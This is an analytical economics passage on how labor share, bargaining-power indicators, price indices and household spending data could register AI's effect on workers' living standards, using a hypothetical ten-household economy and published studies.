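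Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income that people and firms earn from production. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of GDI. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real output growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second.

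The 52.8 and 49.6 percent figures measure different things, so they do not show a three-month drop in the labor share. The 52.8 percent figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own work. The 49.6 percent figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income (GDI). GDI includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were their own tenants, which involves no wages and pulls the share down. Government and nonprofit organizations pull it up, because most of their measured output is staff pay.

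If AI pushes people out of regular jobs, the measured labor share will depend on how self-employment is counted. Suppose one of the nine workers in the ten-household economy, now on $40,000, has to go freelance and earns $20,000 for the same hours, while the owner keeps the other $20,000. Workers' true share of income falls from 45 to 42.5 percent. A measure that counts only employees falls to 40 percent and exaggerates the loss. The business-sector measure is traditionally calculated as if self-employed people earned the same per hour as employees, so it would stay at 45 percent and miss the loss.

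In the August estimates, GDP in current dollars rose at an annual rate of 8.0 percent in the second quarter, or about 1.9 percent in three months. If the labor share of the whole economy shrank in proportion to the business-sector share, which fell from 53.6 to 52.8 percent, then total pay and benefits rose by about 0.4 percent. Consumer prices rose by 1.3 percent, so American workers' combined real pay fell by almost 1 percent. The later, higher estimate of output growth would reduce the loss to perhaps 0.7 percent. These are rough figures for a single quarter, and they mix data on businesses with data on the whole economy.

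AI need not have caused the fall in the labor share. GDP rose by 8.0 percent in current dollars but only 1.5 percent in real terms, so the prices of what the economy produced rose at an annual rate of about 6.4 percent. Consumer prices rose by 5.3 percent overall and by 3.6 percent excluding food and energy. When prices jump, pay that employers set months earlier lags behind, and the labor share falls even if nobody uses AI. Profits are consistent with this explanation. They grew by $400.9 billion in that quarter, after growing by $74.4 billion in the one before.

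### Why a falling share can go with rising wages

Many people treat the labor share as an alarm, on the assumption that a smaller share means poorer workers. David Autor and B.N. Kausik, in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that in most rich countries the opposite holds. Their starting point is an identity:

hourly pay = labor share × output per hour

If output is $100 an hour and the labor share is 60 percent, pay is $60 an hour. If automation then lowers the share to 54 percent, pay falls to $54 if output per hour stays the same. Pay stays at $60 if output rises to $111 an hour, and goes above $60 if output rises further. In the ten-household economy, the share falls from 64 to 45 percent, so real output per worker would have to rise by 43 percent to protect pay. It rises by 34 percent, so the real wage measured with the fixed basket falls by 5.9 percent.

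The disagreement is therefore about how much output rises when the labor share falls. Autor and Kausik estimate this for the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and conclude that a lower share would raise average wages in all twelve. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the average wage. The U.S. share fell by about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019, which would add 0.24 percent a year to wages. They therefore estimate that the falling share produced about 16 percent of real wage growth in that period. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

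The paper's proof that a wage-maximizing share exists is general, but the size of the effect depends on an assumed formula for output. In the simplest version, which is close to the paper's estimate for the United States, output per hour is A × k^(1−λ), where λ is the labor share, k is capital per hour of work, and A is a productivity term that stays fixed when λ changes. Hourly pay is λ times output per hour, and it peaks at λ = 1/ln k.

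Suppose the economy has $180 of capital per hour of work, so k is 180. Then 1/ln k is 0.19, and wages would rise as the labor share fell, until it reached 19 percent. But if an economist measures the same capital in hundreds of dollars, k is 1.8 and 1/ln k is 1.7, or 170 percent. Since the labor share can't exceed 100 percent, every fall in it would then lower wages. The answer changes, even though the economy is the same, because holding A fixed while the labor share changes is a different assumption in each set of units, and nothing in the theorem favors one over the other. The full regression is more elaborate but contains the same term. The theorem is a good reason not to read every fall in the labor share as a loss for workers, but the 16 percent figure is much less secure.

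Even if the estimate is right, it covers only the average wage up to 2019. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that a smaller labor share widens inequality, because few people own much capital.

### When employers have power over pay

The argument also assumes a competitive labor market, where an employer who pays less than a worker's output is worth loses the worker to another firm. In such a market, the labor share falls only when the technology or the amount of capital changes. If the share falls because firms use market power or take a larger cut, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too, with no offsetting gain in output.

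| | Output per hour | Labor share | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | 60% | $60.00 |
| Automation raises output | $115 | 54% | $62.10 |
| Employers gain power over pay | $100 | 54% | $54.00 |

The labor share is 54 percent in both of the later cases, although workers gain in one and lose 10 percent in the other. Output per hour would distinguish the two cases in this table, but in practice technology can raise output at the same time as employers gain power. If output rose to $115 and the two changes together cut the labor share to 50 percent, pay would be $57.50. Pay would have fallen despite higher productivity, and an observer could not tell how much of the loss came from the technology.

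Record profits don't show whether a falling labor share comes from automation or from workers losing power. Profit statistics combine the ordinary return on machines and buildings with whatever a firm gains by underpaying its staff or overcharging its customers. The Economic Policy Institute argues that policy has weakened workers, which would lower the labor share, but so would automation in a fully competitive economy.

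The labor share still has two advantages over the average wage. It is available every quarter, and it falls when a job disappears because that worker's pay leaves the total, while the average wage of those still employed might rise. However, it counts both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's as labor income. Its long decline also began well before today's AI. Autor and Kausik cite a fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and list globalization, weaker unions, changing market structure and demographics among the proposed causes besides technology.

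### Signs of weaker bargaining power

Workers' bargaining power usually comes mainly from being able to leave. One way to measure this is the quit rate, the percentage of employees who leave their jobs by choice in a month. Most people quit because they have found something better or expect to, so the rate tends to fall when workers think offers have become scarce. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, who writes that "tighter job markets give workers options."

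The payroll study contains a hint that workers' job options have weakened. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen for all age groups and at all levels of AI exposure, a pattern economists call "low hire, low fire". The lower separation rate may partly reflect greater job security, but separations include quits, and workers also quit less when they have fewer other jobs to move to. Because the rates fell in the least exposed occupations too, AI is unlikely to be the only reason.

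A drop in quits can also be a false alarm. Quits fall when employers start to treat workers better, when the workforce gets older, or when high mortgage rates make it expensive to move to another city. Quits data also leave out freelancers and people who never got a first job.

Researchers measure the pay gain from changing jobs by following individuals and comparing the raises of those who switch employers with the raises of those who stay. If switchers get 8 percent and stayers get 4 percent, the threat to leave is worth about 4 percent of pay. As the gap narrows, employers have less reason to match outside offers.

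This measure has a problem similar to that of average wages. When offers are scarce, the few people who still switch jobs may be those with excellent offers, so the gap can stay wide while most workers lose any chance to move. Including people who changed jobs because of a layoff narrows the gap, since many of them accept lower pay. The gap is therefore much more informative alongside the number of people who switch and their reasons.

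The markdown is the difference between what a worker adds to her employer's revenue and what she earns, as a percentage of what she adds. If a translator brings in $50 an hour and earns $40, her markdown is 20 percent. In the standard model of an employer with power over pay, the markdown depends on how many workers leave when pay falls. If a 1 percent cut eventually drives away 4 percent of the staff, the most profitable wage is 4/5 of what a worker adds, which is the translator's $40. If AI makes other jobs so scarce that only 3 percent would leave, the most profitable wage falls to 3/4, or $37.50. She would be as productive as before, so measures of output would not reveal the lower wage. Longer hours for the same salary would also widen the markdown, but detecting them well requires time diaries.

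A markdown can also widen without a pay cut. If AI helps the translator bring in $60 an hour and she still earns $40, her markdown rises from 20 to 33 percent. If prices are stable, her real wage is unchanged, so she is no worse off materially, but she receives none of the gain.

### Which signs would come first

Hiring would probably fall first, because a firm can stop recruiting in a week without breaking any contract. The payroll data fit this, since the gap in hiring of young workers opened after 2022 and pay had hardly responded by mid-2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the study's main results monthly.

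Quits would likely fall next, once workers noticed that openings were scarce, followed by the pay gain from changing jobs. The pay of people who stay would move later, because many employers revise it only once a year and avoid outright cuts. During inflation, though, they can lower real pay by giving raises below inflation. This order is inferred from how workers and employers make these decisions, and a different kind of shock could change it. If a company replaced a whole department with software overnight, layoffs would come before any fall in quits.

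The markdown might widen early, but nobody can observe it directly. Economists usually estimate it from firms' accounts, which arrive a year or more late. The estimate also requires a formula for how much an extra worker adds to revenue.

AI makes that estimate harder. Suppose the translator could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, her agency earns $50 from each hour of her work, and the two sides split the difference, so she gets $40. Then software becomes available that could do the same work for $42 an hour. The agency doesn't buy it, but it will no longer pay her more than $42, and splitting the new difference gives her $36, a tenth less than before. Measured against the $50 she brings in, her markdown has grown from 20 to 28 percent. But because the agency could replace her for $42, her work could also be valued at $42, and by that measure her markdown has shrunk to 14 percent.

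## Price indices

In the ten-household economy, the same 20 percent pay cut lowers the real wage by 24 percent or raises it by 40 percent, depending on how one measures prices. Statistical agencies choose a measure using standard procedures, which they designed mainly for goods that have a price and change slowly. Many AI services are free and change every few months.

### How agencies build an index

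A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services that represents what households buy. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS (2026), has 760 items in its basket. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) draws on monthly prices from about 22,000 shops, hospitals and other businesses and about 6,000 homes in 75 urban areas. Agencies give each item a weight equal to its share of household spending, which they estimate mostly from surveys. If rent has a weight of 30 percent and rises by 10 percent while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 3 percent.

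Products also change, so agencies have to separate price increases from improvements in quality. They usually use the matched-model method, following the price of one product until shops stop selling it and then switching to a replacement. For some goods, they use hedonic adjustment, which uses the prices of many products to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. If a new laptop costs $100 more than the old one and buyers value its extra memory at $60, the index records a rise of $40.

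Spending habits change too, so the ONS updates its basket and weights once a year. It collects January prices for both the old basket and the new one so that it can join the two series, a method economists call chaining. If the index is 120 in January and the new basket costs 2 percent more in June than in January, the June index is 122.4.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now updates the weights of its headline index every January instead of every two years, but the 2026 weights are still based on spending in 2024 (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026, *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*). A lapse in government funding also stopped interviews for the spending survey in October and November 2025, leaving a gap in the data (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

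### How free AI services enter the index

A free chatbot has zero weight in a price index because consumers spend nothing on it, so the index stays the same however much the chatbot improves. Most people who use AI use free versions. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz 2025) cites figures from May 2025 that put ChatGPT's standard subscribers at 15.5 million and its weekly users at about 400 million, which means about 4 percent of users had a standard subscription.

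A service that used to cost money still has a weight when it becomes free, so an index could in principle record the saving. The fixed-basket figure of 0.85 for the ten households assumes that statisticians treat AI tutoring, accounting and translation as the old services at a 95 percent discount. But an agency that uses matched models might keep tracking the fees of human tutors and accountants. If those fees stay level, the index comes to 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.04, and the real wage falls by 23 percent instead of 5.9 percent. A year or two later, the spending survey shows that hardly anyone hires tutors, and their weight shrinks to almost nothing. But agencies link the old and new baskets so that a change of weights doesn't move the index, which means the index never records the discount.

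If an AI service is as good as the human service it replaces, a price index that doesn't count the switch to the cheaper service as a fall in price exaggerates workers' material loss. But if a child needs a teacher in the room to keep working, treating a chatbot as the same service at a lower price would hide part of the loss.

An index can also miss improvements in services that people pay for. Suppose a subscription stays at $20 a month for two years, while the AI goes from making frequent mistakes in tax returns to making almost none. A matched-model index records no price change. Coyle and Poquiz expect such gains to be common, because AI systems keep improving without a change in price. They consider hedonic adjustment easier for goods like cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. They also warn that AI lets sellers charge each customer a different price, which makes it hard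 for an agency to find a typical price.

Barbarino and colleagues explain that matched models used to work better for software because shops cut the price of the old version when a new one came out, and the discount reflected what the new features were worth to buyers. Subscriptions that update continuously leave no old version on sale. Companies may also raise subscription prices because customers use AI features more and each query uses computing power. Part of the increase then pays for greater use, but the index records all of it as inflation.

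### When better software looked more expensive

American data showed these problems in early 2026. The price index for computer software and accessories had fallen by about 5 percent a year for 25 years, but from November 2025 to March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent. Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026) reports a 17 percent rise over the year to June, the largest on record. Software became much more capable during this time, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not explicitly adjust this category for quality.

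Part of the increase was real, because the category includes flash drives. Barbarino and colleagues found that popular models cost about 70 percent more than in November 2025, largely because data centers were buying so much memory. To estimate how much software had improved, they compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a range of tests and found an average gain of 39 percent in four months. They then removed flash drives and other storage media from the category and adjusted for the software gain. The 73 percent increase fell to 22 percent if a quarter of the gain reached consumer software, and to 1 percent if half of it did.

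Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect measure of the quality of consumer software. A 39 percent higher score also need not be worth 39 percent more money to a user. Their calculation therefore shows how sensitive the index is to quality adjustment, but not what the right adjustment is.

The effect of software prices on overall inflation depended on their weight in the index. Software and accessories make up 0.035 percent of the core consumer price index (CPI), which excludes food and energy, and 1.2 percent of the core personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, 34 times as much. The CPI weight comes from what households remember spending, while the PCE weight starts from what businesses reported selling to consumers in 2017. Software therefore accounted for about 0.66 percentage points of the 4.4 percent annual rate of core PCE inflation, but less than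 0.03 points of core CPI inflation.

### Where agencies put AI subscriptions

AI subscriptions don't fit well into the existing categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts downloadable software and phone apps in one category and internet access, web hosting and file storage in another, and neither definition mentions AI. A chatbot subscription bought in an app store seems to belong in the first. One bought on the company's website fits neither well, because the second category excludes fees for services that particular websites provide. The average American household reported spending $31 on software and apps in 2024, less than the price of two months of a $20-a-month subscription. Either few households were paying for AI then, or they recorded the payments in another category or forgot to report them.

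In Britain, *Consumer Price Inflation* (2026) lists the 27 items that the ONS added to its basket for 2026. They include houmous, dashboard cameras, pet grooming and a pay-TV item that covers streaming, but no AI service. The ONS limits the size of the basket to control costs and warns against treating its contents as a ranking of popularity, so an item may be missing even if many people buy it.

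In 2026, the EU's harmonized index adopted a new classification that moved software from recreation to "Information and communication" (ECB, 2026). The French statistics office's *Consult the ECOICOP v2 European Classification of Individual Consumption by Purpose* (Insee, 2026) lists headings in that category for software and for information and communication services, which include subscriptions. An AI subscription could plausibly go under either heading.

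### Why the formula matters

Even an agency that recorded the 95 percent discount correctly would have to decide how to average it with other prices. With s₀ and s₁ for a good's budget share before and after the change, and r for its new price divided by its old price, the four best-known formulas are:

- Laspeyres = Σ s₀ × r
- Paasche = 1 / Σ (s₁ / r)
- Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)
- Törnqvist = the product over all goods of r^((s₀ + s₁)/2)

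The Laspeyres, or fixed-basket, index measures price changes for the old basket of goods, and the Paasche index does so for the new one. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices use both baskets.

A worker who buys essentials and AI services in the same proportions whatever they cost spends 1.2 percent of her budget on AI services after the price change, down from 20 percent. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices are both 0.85, so the Fisher index is too, and her real wage falls by 5.9 percent. This is correct because she can buy 5.9 percent less of everything. The Törnqvist index weights AI services by the average of the two shares, 10.6 percent. The result is 1.05^0.894 × 0.05^0.106 = 0.76, so prices appear to fall by 24 percent and her real wage appears to rise by 5 percent.

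The error arises because her spending on AI services falls quickly as they get cheaper. Their share of her spending is already down to about 11 percent when the price has halved, and the price then falls by another 90 percent. The Törnqvist index weights the whole fall by a share that matches her spending only near the start.

The Fisher index is right for this worker only because she never substitutes between goods. For a household with an elasticity of substitution of one, the Törnqvist index is exact, and the Fisher index makes the household look much better off than it is.

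| Elasticity of substitution | True change in real wage | Laspeyres | Törnqvist | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down 5.9% | down 5.9% | up 5% | down 5.9% |
| 0.6 | up 11% | down 5.9% | up 15% | up 31% |
| 1 | up 40% | down 5.9% | up 40% | up 89% |

Economists usually prefer the Fisher and Törnqvist indices because both come very close to the true cost of living when prices change by a few percent. A 95 percent drop is far outside that range, but chaining splits it into smaller steps and updates the budget shares at each one. For the worker who never substitutes, a chained Törnqvist index puts the fall in the real wage at 3.2 percent with two equal steps, 5.2 percent with four and 5.8 percent with twelve. With twelve steps, every Törnqvist and Fisher figure in the table is within a percentage point of the true change.

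This only works if the price falls gradually and the agency has spending data for each step. If a company releases a free tutor overnight, there are no steps in between. Because zero raised to any positive power is zero, a price of exactly zero makes the Törnqvist index zero, which makes the real wage infinite. An agency would presumably leave the item out to avoid this, and the index would then miss the gain.

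The headline indices in the United States, Britain and the EU keep their weights fixed within each year and link the years together, so over a single year they behave much like the Laspeyres column. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a chained CPI. The Bureau assumes the elasticity of 0.6 for its early estimates and uses a Törnqvist index chained every month for the final version. It can calculate the final version only when the spending data arrive, so it revises the most recent 10 to 12 months. The PCE index is a chained Fisher index.

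The formulas err in different directions when AI services suddenly become almost free. If prices are measured correctly, a fixed basket never understates what a household needs to live as well as before, so it can only err by making households look worse off than they are. In the table, every error in the Törnqvist and Fisher indices overstates the gain.

### Whose spending sets the weights

Households that spend more count for more in the national weights. The original example hid this effect because all ten households had the same budget shares. Suppose instead that the nine worker households spend 90 percent of their budgets on essentials and 10 percent on services AI can supply, while the owner spends 60 and 40 percent. The owner accounts for 36 percent of all spending, so the national weights are 79 percent for essentials and 21 percent for the services, almost the same as in the original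 example.

With the same price changes, the national fixed-basket index falls to 0.84, which implies that workers' real pay fell by 5 percent. The workers' own index falls only to 0.95, which implies a 16 percent fall. An index that counts every household equally falls to 0.92, which implies a 13 percent fall. The national index misses most of the workers' loss because it includes the owner's past spending of $100,000 a year on services that are now almost free.

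Actual price data show a similar but slower pattern. Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, combined American price and spending data to calculate a separate price index for each percentile of household income. From 1955 to 2019, prices rose by about 875 percent for households at the bottom and 700 percent for those at the top, because prices rose more slowly for the goods that richer people buy.

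Separate indices don't fully solve the problem, because people's incomes change. A family that was poor in 1955 and comfortable in 2019 at first spent mostly on food and rent, and later bought more of the luxuries that had become relatively cheap. The index for its early years gives those luxuries little weight, so it misses a price fall that benefits the family later.

Jaravel and Lashkari therefore define real consumption as the amount a household would have to spend, at the prices of one chosen base year, to live as well as it actually did. They start in the base year, where real consumption equals spending. For each neighboring year, they calculate every household's inflation from its own budget shares and check how accumulated inflation varies with income. The correction then takes roughly this form:

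growth in real consumption = (growth in spending − own inflation) / (1 + e)

Here e is the percentage by which accumulated prices since the base year are higher for a household that is 1 percent better off. If richer households have had lower inflation since the base year, e is negative. If e is −0.1, a family whose spending grew 3 percent faster than its own prices gained 3 / 0.9, or 3.3 percent. Likewise, a translator whose spending fell 3 percent behind her own prices lost 3.3 percent, because she also lost access to the goods that became cheap.

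With 2019 as the base year, the correction lowers average growth in real consumption from 2.07 to 1.89 percent a year. That 0.18-point difference is larger than the 0.11-point gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices over the same period. Growth is lower because households in 1955 started from a higher living standard, measured at 2019 prices, than the standard figures imply. They spent more on necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time.

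In *Measuring Price Inflation and Growth in Economic Well‑Being with Income‑Dependent Preferences* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary of the research, Lashkari explains that whether official statistics overstate or understate Americans' gains depends on the base year. With 1984 prices, the standard figures understate growth from 1984 to 2019. The correction assumes that households with the same income have the same preferences, although an extension allows for age and other recorded traits.

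### When people's wants change

*Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, by Baqaee and Burstein, examines what happens when budget shares change because of incomes or tastes, and not only prices. Suppose essentials become about 30 percent more expensive relative to everything else, and their budget share rises steadily from 60 to 80 percent because people want more care. A chained index gives the price increase an average weight of 70 percent, which adds about 21 percent to the cost of living. For someone with today's wants, who would spend 80 percent of her budget on essentials at either set of prices, it adds about 24 percent. At the original 60 percent share, it would have added 18 percent, so the chained index captures only half the effect of the change in wants.

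This is why Baqaee and Burstein conclude that Baumol's cost disease can matter twice as much for welfare as standard measures imply. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of work that is hard to make more productive, such as care, to become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of people's spending. If that share rose only because people kept buying similar amounts as prices went up, the chained index would be right.

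The error can also make AI look less beneficial than it is. If people come to want AI services more while those services get cheaper, a chained index gives the price fall too little weight for people with today's tastes. Correcting for this requires knowing why spending changed. Baqaee and Burstein use estimated elasticities of substitution to determine this, but no such estimates exist for price falls as large as those in the ten-household economy. Jaravel and Lashkari avoid elasticities by comparing households, but their method can't detect a change in tastes that affects everyone and is unrelated to income, age or any other recorded trait.

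### An index for workers

The United States already has a price index for a group of workers, the CPI for urban wage earners and clerical workers (CPI-W). It is based on the spending of households that get more than half their income from such jobs, about 30 percent of the population. With 1982–84 set to 100, the CPI-W stood at 331 in October 2026, compared with 338 for the index covering all urban consumers. Prices for these workers have therefore risen slightly less than average since the early 1980s. One reason may be that the CPI-W excludes most retired people, since Liberty Street Economics finds that older consumers have had higher inflation.

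The Consumer Price Index for Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers (CPI-W) is poorly suited to detecting harm from job loss because it counts a household only if at least one earner worked for at least 37 of the previous 52 weeks. When a clerk loses her job and her family cuts back to rent and food, the family may drop out of the group whose spending sets the index's weights.

### The case for an essentials index

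Some economists would track the cost of necessities separately. TribLive describes one such measure, the American Institute for Economic Research's everyday price index, which is meant to cover daily purchases that people can't easily avoid. The case for a separate measure is strongest for households that never bought services like tutoring or accounting, because a general index can fall when those services get cheaper even if these households' own costs don't.

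The table shows recent American price changes, compounded from the monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October release.

| Item | Weight in the CPI | Change, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 7.7% | up 0.6% |
| Food | 13.4% | up 0.6% |
| Day care and preschool | 0.7% | up 1.0% |
| Nursing homes and adult day services | 0.2% | up 1.4% |
| Gasoline | 4.1% | up 14% |
| Internet services | 0.9% | down 2.5% |
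| Software and accessories | 0.03% | down 3.3% |
| All items | 100% | up 1.4% |

Digital services became cheaper while housing, food and care became more expensive, but digital services have such small weights that they barely affected the total. The gap is much larger over the long run. Rent is 4.5 times its 1982–84 level and food is 3.5 times, while communication, which includes phones, software and internet access, costs 26 percent less than in December 1997. Digital services can also become more expensive. *Federal data underscores meteoric rise of streaming subscription prices in 2025* (2026) reports that subscription and rental prices for videos and video games rose by 19.5 percent in December 2025.

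Gasoline prices illustrate a weakness of using an essentials index to monitor the effects of AI. Gasoline, which commuters have to buy, cost 37 percent more in October 2026 than a year earlier. An essentials index would have risen sharply and correctly shown a loss for drivers, but rising fuel prices provide little evidence of how AI is affecting workers. Removing energy would make the index steadier but less accurate as a measure of what families pay.

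Statistical agencies disagree about how to count housing costs. The American index gives a weight of 26 percent to the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. Britain publishes one index with owners' housing costs and one without. A European Union regulation (2025) defines an index for these costs that is separate from the headline one. The same rise in housing costs could therefore lower measured real wages in one country more than in another.

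The main objection to an essentials index is that it leaves out real gains. It shows a 24 percent loss for the example worker, although she could still buy 95 percent of her old essentials ($40,000 / $42,000) if she gave up AI services. Medical or legal advice may be as necessary as food, and an agency that left it off the list of essentials would miss the savings if AI made it cheap.

Analysts learn more from an essentials index if they subtract the cost of essentials from income instead of dividing pay by their price. Before AI arrived, the worker had $10,000 left after buying her essentials. Afterwards, she would be $2,000 short if she tried to buy the same ones. This calculation leaves out the value of AI services, so it can't show whether she is worse off overall. It does show that she must cut back on housing, food or care, whichever price index formula is used.

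## Household spending

A worker who is $2,000 short of what her old essentials cost has to cut something, and spending surveys record what people cut. In the U.S. survey, about 20,000 households describe their large and regular purchases to interviewers, and about 11,000 keep a diary of everyday ones. Analysts calculate two quite different statistics from the answers and call both "consumption shares".

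A good's budget share is its share of a household's spending, and a group's consumption share is its share of the whole country's spending. In the ten-household economy, the nine workers' consumption share falls from 64 to 45 percent, matching the labor share, because every household spends its whole income. The budget share of essentials stays at 80 percent if the elasticity of substitution is one, and rises to as much as 99 percent if it is lower.

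### What a food budget reveals

In 1857, the statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on food, and the pattern still holds. According to FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the tenth of American households with the highest incomes spent an average of $19,352 on food in 2024. This was roughly 11 percent of their spending, compared with 13 percent for all households.

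An Engel curve plots the budget share of a good against income or total spending. Food's share falls as income rises, so it gives a clue to a household's standard of living even when prices are badly measured. Suppose families with $50,000 in income spend 15 percent of it on food. Years later, families whose real income is the same by the official price index spend 13 percent. If 13 percent was typical of families with $61,000 in the first year, the later families seem to live as well as those did. That would mean the price index overstated inflation.

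The economist Bruce Hamilton turned this reasoning into a widely used method. It assumes that

food share = a + c × ln(price of food / price of other goods) + b × ln(spending / price index)

where b is negative. In the example b is −0.1, so a food share 2 points lower means a living standard about 22 percent higher. Hamilton applied the method to the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when measured real incomes stagnated but food shares kept falling. A replication puts the true price level in 1991 about 28 percent below the one that the consumer price index implied, counting from 1974.

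Almås, Beatty and Crossley report the replication in *Lost in translation* (2019) and argue that the method contradicts itself. It estimates one price index and applies it to everybody, which is right only if rich and poor households divide their budgets in the same way. But then the food share would be the same at every income and could not be used to measure living standards. If the food share varies with income, rich and poor households buy different things, and their costs of living rise at different rates.

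Almås and colleagues show that Hamilton's method measures the cost of living of a household at bare subsistence, while the official index measures that of a fairly affluent household, between the 68th and 77th percentiles of income in those years. Food became cheaper relative to other goods, which helped the poor most, so part of the 28 percent gap was only the difference between inflation for poor and affluent households. The data aren't enough to determine how poor the subsistence household is, but under two plausible assumptions about this, the gap shrinks to 22 or 23 percent.

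If AI makes services cheaper while essentials get more expensive, this error would reverse. The method would measure inflation for the poorest households, who gain least from cheap services, so it would overstate the losses of all richer households.

### How the Indian poor stopped catching up

Correcting Hamilton's method for each income level makes complete price data necessary again. In *Measuring Welfare and Inequality with Incomplete Price Information*, Atkin, Faber and colleagues (2020) avoid this requirement by looking at how households divide their spending within a small group of goods.

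Suppose Indian families who spent 100 rupees a person each month in 1987 split their raw food money 60 to 40 between grain and vegetables, and families with the same split in 2000 spent 270 rupees. If grain and vegetable prices rose by the same percentage, the two groups lived equally well, so the cost of that standard of living rose 170 percent. Better-off families, who split the money 40 to 60, might have spent 200 rupees in 1987 and 500 in 2000, a rise of 150 percent. This method gives a separate inflation rate for each level of income, using only the prices of grain and vegetables.

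This method requires an assumption that economists call quasi-separability. Under this assumption, the prices of other goods, such as bicycles or doctors' visits, can affect how much a family spends on raw food in total, but they affect the split between grain and vegetables only by making the family richer or poorer.

Atkin and colleagues applied the method to two national surveys of about 80,000 rural households each, from 1987–88 and 1999–2000. They had reliable prices for 132 foods and fuels, which made up about three quarters of spending. Spending per person more than tripled in rupees, and it grew fastest among the poor. Dividing spending by a food and fuel price index suggests the poor were catching up in real terms too.

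The new method removes that catching-up. For the poorest households, it gives about the same inflation as the food and fuel index, between 160 and 180 percent. For richer households, it gives significantly lower inflation, so if anything their living standards grew faster than those of the poor.

Richer households probably gained from manufactured goods and services, which made up about a third of the richest tenth's spending. India cut its tariffs in these years, and the range and quality of its manufactures improved. This explanation is an inference, since the method was designed to work without the prices of manufactured goods and services. The result changed little when the researchers tried 108 other ways of grouping the goods. Changing tastes are a greater concern, because if families of all incomes had started eating more vegetables for their health, the method would have wrongly shown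 a rise in living standards.

A milder version of the same pattern appeared in the United States in late 2025, when lower-income and rural households faced higher inflation than higher-income ones, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data reported by The Republic.

### Why cheap AI raises the essentials share

A rising budget share for essentials would be a poor indicator of harm during a transition to cheap AI, although it is normally a sign of hardship. Suppose a household with an unchanged income of $50,000 spends $10,000 on AI services and $7,500, or 15 percent, on food. If the services become free and the household spreads the $10,000 proportionally over everything else it buys, it can buy 25 percent more of all those things. But food rises to 18.75 percent of its budget, which implies a living standard 31 percent lower on the Engel curve with a slope of −0.1.

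The relative-price term in Hamilton's equation could correct the mistake if the statistical agency recorded the price fall, but agencies often won't, as the previous section explained. In the ten-household economy, the owner's income rises by 76 percent, and the essentials share of the owner's budget rises just as much as the workers' does, from 80 to 93 percent at an elasticity of 0.6.

One remedy is to apply the Indian method and compare how families divide their spending within essentials, which doesn't require knowing what any AI service costs. Suppose that before AI, families with incomes of $50,000 spent 30 percent of their food money on eating out, and families with incomes of $40,000 spent 25 percent. A worker whose pay has fallen from $50,000 to $40,000 now spends 27 percent. That was typical of families with about $44,000, so she is roughly 12 percent worse off than before, though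 her pay fell 20 percent.

Relative prices within the group still matter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), American households spent 11.7 percent more on meat, poultry, fish and eggs in 2025 than in 2024, and 4.9 percent less on cereals and bakery products, although the second change is within the margin of error. Families may have been moving to better food, or meat may have cost more. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.7 that Atkin and colleagues assumed for Indian food, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of meat would raise spending on meat relative to cereals by about 3 percent with no change in living standards.

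AI could also shift food spending from eating out to cooking at home among people who are no poorer. People who lose their jobs have more time to cook, and an AI that plans meals makes cooking easier.

Inferring welfare from families' food choices can miss the value of free AI services. If AI replaces a tutor the family used to pay, the family has more money and may eat out more. But if the family could never have afforded a tutor, a free AI tutor leaves its budget unchanged and gives it little reason to change what it eats, so the method would estimate the tutor's value as close to zero. The method is therefore best suited to detecting changes in what families can afford, and the value of new free goods needs separate evidence.

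Another remedy is to compare households that had equal total spending before AI arrived. Suppose translators and nurses each spent $50,000 a year, 80 percent of it on essentials, and that share later rises to 93 percent for nurses and 96 percent for translators. Both groups face the same prices for AI services, so the 13-point rise common to both may be harmless. The extra 3 points suggest that the translators have become poorer than the nurses. But this comparison can't detect a loss that hits both groups, and it could mislead if translators bought more tutoring and accounting than nurses before AI arrived.

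### How much the richest tenth spends

Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, that the top 10 percent of earners did 49.2 percent of all US consumer spending, the highest share since the data began in 1989. The figure became a symbol of the "K-shaped economy", in which the rich pull ahead while everyone else stalls.

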